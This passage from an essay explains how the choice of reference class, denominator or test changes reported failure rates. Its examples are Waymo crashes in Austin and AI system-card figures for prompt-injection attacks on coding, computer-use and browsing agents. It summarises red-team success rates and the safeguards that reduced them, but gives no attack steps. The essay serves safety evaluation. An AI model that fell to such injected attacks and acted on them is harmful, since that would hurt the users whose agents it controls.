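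| Using a computer | 2 of 2,800 (0.07%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Browsing, without extra safeguards | 29 of 1,100 (2.6%) | 10 of 110 (9%) |
| Browsing, with extra safeguards | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 110 |

For computer use, the two successes give a rate of 0.07% per attempt or 14% per scenario. Someone who expects a single attack might use the first, while someone who expects a persistent attacker needs the second. Treating the 2,800 attempts as independent gives an interval of 0.01% to 0.26%, but they all came from 14 scenarios, and the interval for 2 in 14 is 1.8% to 43%. The last row has no successes, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% per attempt or 2.7% per scenario.

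None of these is a base rate for ordinary use. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker had trained against the same scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. The browsing tests used attacks that had first worked on an older model, and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the new model would always encounter the attack.

In June 2026, OpenAI said it based its system cards and launch decisions on failure rates from deliberately difficult prompts. Those rates are useful for comparing one model with the next, but they are a poor guide to how often customers will see a failure. Replaying real conversations gives a better estimate, except for the rarest harms, for which OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing.

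Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can choose whether to give these estimates in numbers or words, so a rating such as "low" is acceptable.

### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to recalculate the figure and see what a different choice of class would have done to it. That requires seven things:

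1. a definition of the failure, including what counts as a single failure
2. every reference class the analyst considered
3. the number of failures and the exposure in each class, including classes with no failures
4. the rule for choosing or blending classes, with the date she fixed it and the data she had seen by then
5. the resulting figure, with its interval
6. the figure that each rejected class would have given
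7. the event that would make her revise it

For driverless cars, the RAVE checklist covers much of the first and third items. The sixth item takes little extra work because the analyst has already done the calculations, and it shows whether the choice of class matters.

A paragraph for Austin might read as follows. It supposes that the official's office chose its method in advance.

> We estimate that Waymo's driverless cars will have 1.6 crashes per million miles on Austin's surface streets, or 0.46 times the rate for human drivers there (95% range 0.14 to 0.97). We count any crash that a reasonable person would report to the police, whoever caused it. Waymo had two such crashes in 0.555 million miles in Austin in 2024, and 62 in 49.4 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles from 2021 to 2024. In January 2024, before we saw any crash data from Austin, we decided to blend Austin's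 record with the other three cities'. Austin's record alone gives a ratio of 1.04 (0.13 to 3.7), and pooling all four cities gives 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40). Applying the other three cities' crashes per mile to Austin gives 0.36. If cities differ half or twice as much as we estimate, our ratio becomes 0.37 or 0.67. Our range leaves out errors in the human rate and in deciding which crashes to count. We will recalculate the figure if Waymo has five or more crashes in its next million miles in Austin, or makes a major change to its software or service area.

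The sentence about January 2024 is the hardest to write truthfully because the IIHS has already published the counts, so anyone who chooses a rule for them now knows what answer it will give. The official can still choose a rule for the next million miles in advance and record the date.

The threshold of five crashes comes from the blended estimate. If that estimate is right, Waymo has about a 5% chance of five or more crashes in the next million miles. If its cars crash as often as people do in Austin, the chance is 27%, so the threshold would probably miss the problem at first. Lowering the threshold to four raises the chance of detection to 46% and the chance of a false alarm to 11%.

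Late information can also require a revision. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether a crash caused a serious injury, and marks the outcome "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Its record of no serious-injury crashes in Austin could therefore change without another crash. If a late report showed that one earlier crash had caused a serious injury, the top of the two-sided interval would rise from 0.175 to 0.26 per million miles, well above the human benchmark of 0.17.

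### How a reviewer can spot a class chosen for its answer

An analyst who tries several classes and reports only the most flattering one may not have said anything false. Suppose a system's true failure rate implies an average of three failures in each of ten separate classes. Any one class has a 5% chance of containing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the ten contains none is 40%. The analyst could then report on that class alone and accurately state that it had no failures.

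The easiest place to start is with exclusions. A reviewer should ask why each one was made and whether the comparison data leave out the same cases. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, and those in which the car was in a valid parking space, because police data don't count such vehicles either. It also publishes the identification numbers of its federal crash reports and marks which outcomes each one counts towards, so anyone who disagrees with an exclusion can put the crash back and recalculate the rate. Without a reason or a list, a reviewer can't tell whether an exclusion was necessary or just convenient.

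Changing the denominator can improve a figure without any change in the system. Fable 5.1's coding test shows how large the effect can be. Of the requests that got a valid response, safety classifiers sent about 95% to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic reports both figures, but a developer could have put only the zero in its summary.

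The 9.26% is more relevant to a customer, who gets the whole product, including the older model. Another safeguard, which checks the material an agent reads, reduces that rate to 2.05%. The zero is for the new model, but it comes from 369 requests, which give an upper bound on the rate of about 0.8% even if they were independent. The classifiers had also let these requests through, so the requests may have been easier to handle safely.

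Changing the test can reverse a ranking. Under the older coding attack, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. Under a stronger version, the figures were 57% and 91%, so Fable 5.1 went from being the less resistant model to the more resistant one. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attack as its main coding test from now on. Because it ran both attacks on the same models, readers can see how the change affects the results. A reviewer should ask for results under both the old and new versions whenever a report replaces a test, a definition or a unit of exposure.

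Missing classes are harder to notice because the report doesn't mention them. A reviewer can ask for the figures from the next broader and next narrower classes. In Waymo's case, a report would need to give both the overall rate and Austin's rate to show the two crashes in Austin and how well the cars had done elsewhere.

Outside reviewers can find similar gaps in arguments that don't use rates. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) on the danger of AI automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR objects that the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for external reviews of its risk reports. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, to request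 a review and approve the choice of reviewers. That should make it harder for the company to choose a sympathetic reviewer.

A count of zero failures is hard to interpret without its exposure, the number of cases in which someone could have noticed a failure. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions, but the card's summary doesn't give the number of completions monitored. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological weapons filters did not run on those 133 million chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Adding them to the exposure would lower the rate of blocked requests, because the filters could not have blocked any requests in those chats.

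In a long report, a reviewer can also check whether the headline figures consistently come from the reference class with the lowest failure rate. Suppose a report covers five kinds of failure, each with four plausible classes, and every headline figure uses the lowest rate. If each class is equally likely to have the lowest rate and the five cases are independent, a rule fixed in advance would produce this pattern in about one in 1,000 reports. Real classes overlap, so the true chance would be higher, but the pattern would still justify asking when the developer chose its rule.

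### Reporting only a range

Some people would object to choosing one figure. The classes for Austin give ratios from 0.25 to 1.04, and no evidence available in 2024 could show which was right, so reporting 0.46 may suggest knowledge that nobody had. *Imprecise probability* is the view that someone in this position should hold a range or set of probabilities instead of a single one. Kyburg's rules already give ranges, and Lohn's separation of evidence from ignorance has a similar purpose.

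A range also shows how much the evidence has improved. An estimate can stay at 0.46 as the data grow from half a million miles to 20 million, while the range becomes much narrower. If a report gives only the point estimate, readers can't see that improvement.

The usual reply is that a decision implies a single figure anyway. The late-night contract is worth signing if Waymo's ratio is below 0.71. An official who believes only that the ratio is between 0.14 and 0.97 must still sign or refuse, but her choice shows only whether she is acting as if it were below or above 0.71. Setting a price narrows the implied figure much further. An insurer that charges $160,000 per million miles to cover crashes costing $100,000 each, with nothing added for expenses or profit, is using a rate of 1.6 crashes per million miles.

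Defenders of ranges can answer with a rule that doesn't require a single figure, but the obvious rules have odd results. One is to change a policy only if the change looks better at every point in the range. If human drivers have the contract, the official keeps them, because switching to Waymo would lose money at a ratio of 0.97. If Waymo has the contract, she keeps Waymo, because returning to human drivers would save $100,000 but, at a ratio of 0.14, would add about three crashes costing a total of $300,000. The evidence and prices are the same in both cases, so the rule preserves whatever arrangement came first.

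Another rule is to assume the worst ratio in the range, 0.97. This avoids the dependence on history, but it still reduces the range to a single, pessimistic figure. A compromise gives some weight to the worst end of the range and the rest to the best end. The official would then sign if the weight on the worst end was below about 69%, but she has to choose that weight herself because the crash data don't determine it.

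A range also depends on the choice of reference class. The range of 0.14 to 0.97 uses the other three cities as the broad class, while Austin's record alone gives 0.13 to 3.7. An analyst can therefore choose a class to get a preferred range as easily as to get a preferred point estimate.

The reply is weaker when every value in the range leads to the same choice. If Waymo charged only $5,000 more than the human drivers, the contract would be worth signing at any ratio below about 0.99. The whole range, from 0.14 to 0.97, is below that, so the official could sign without choosing a single value.
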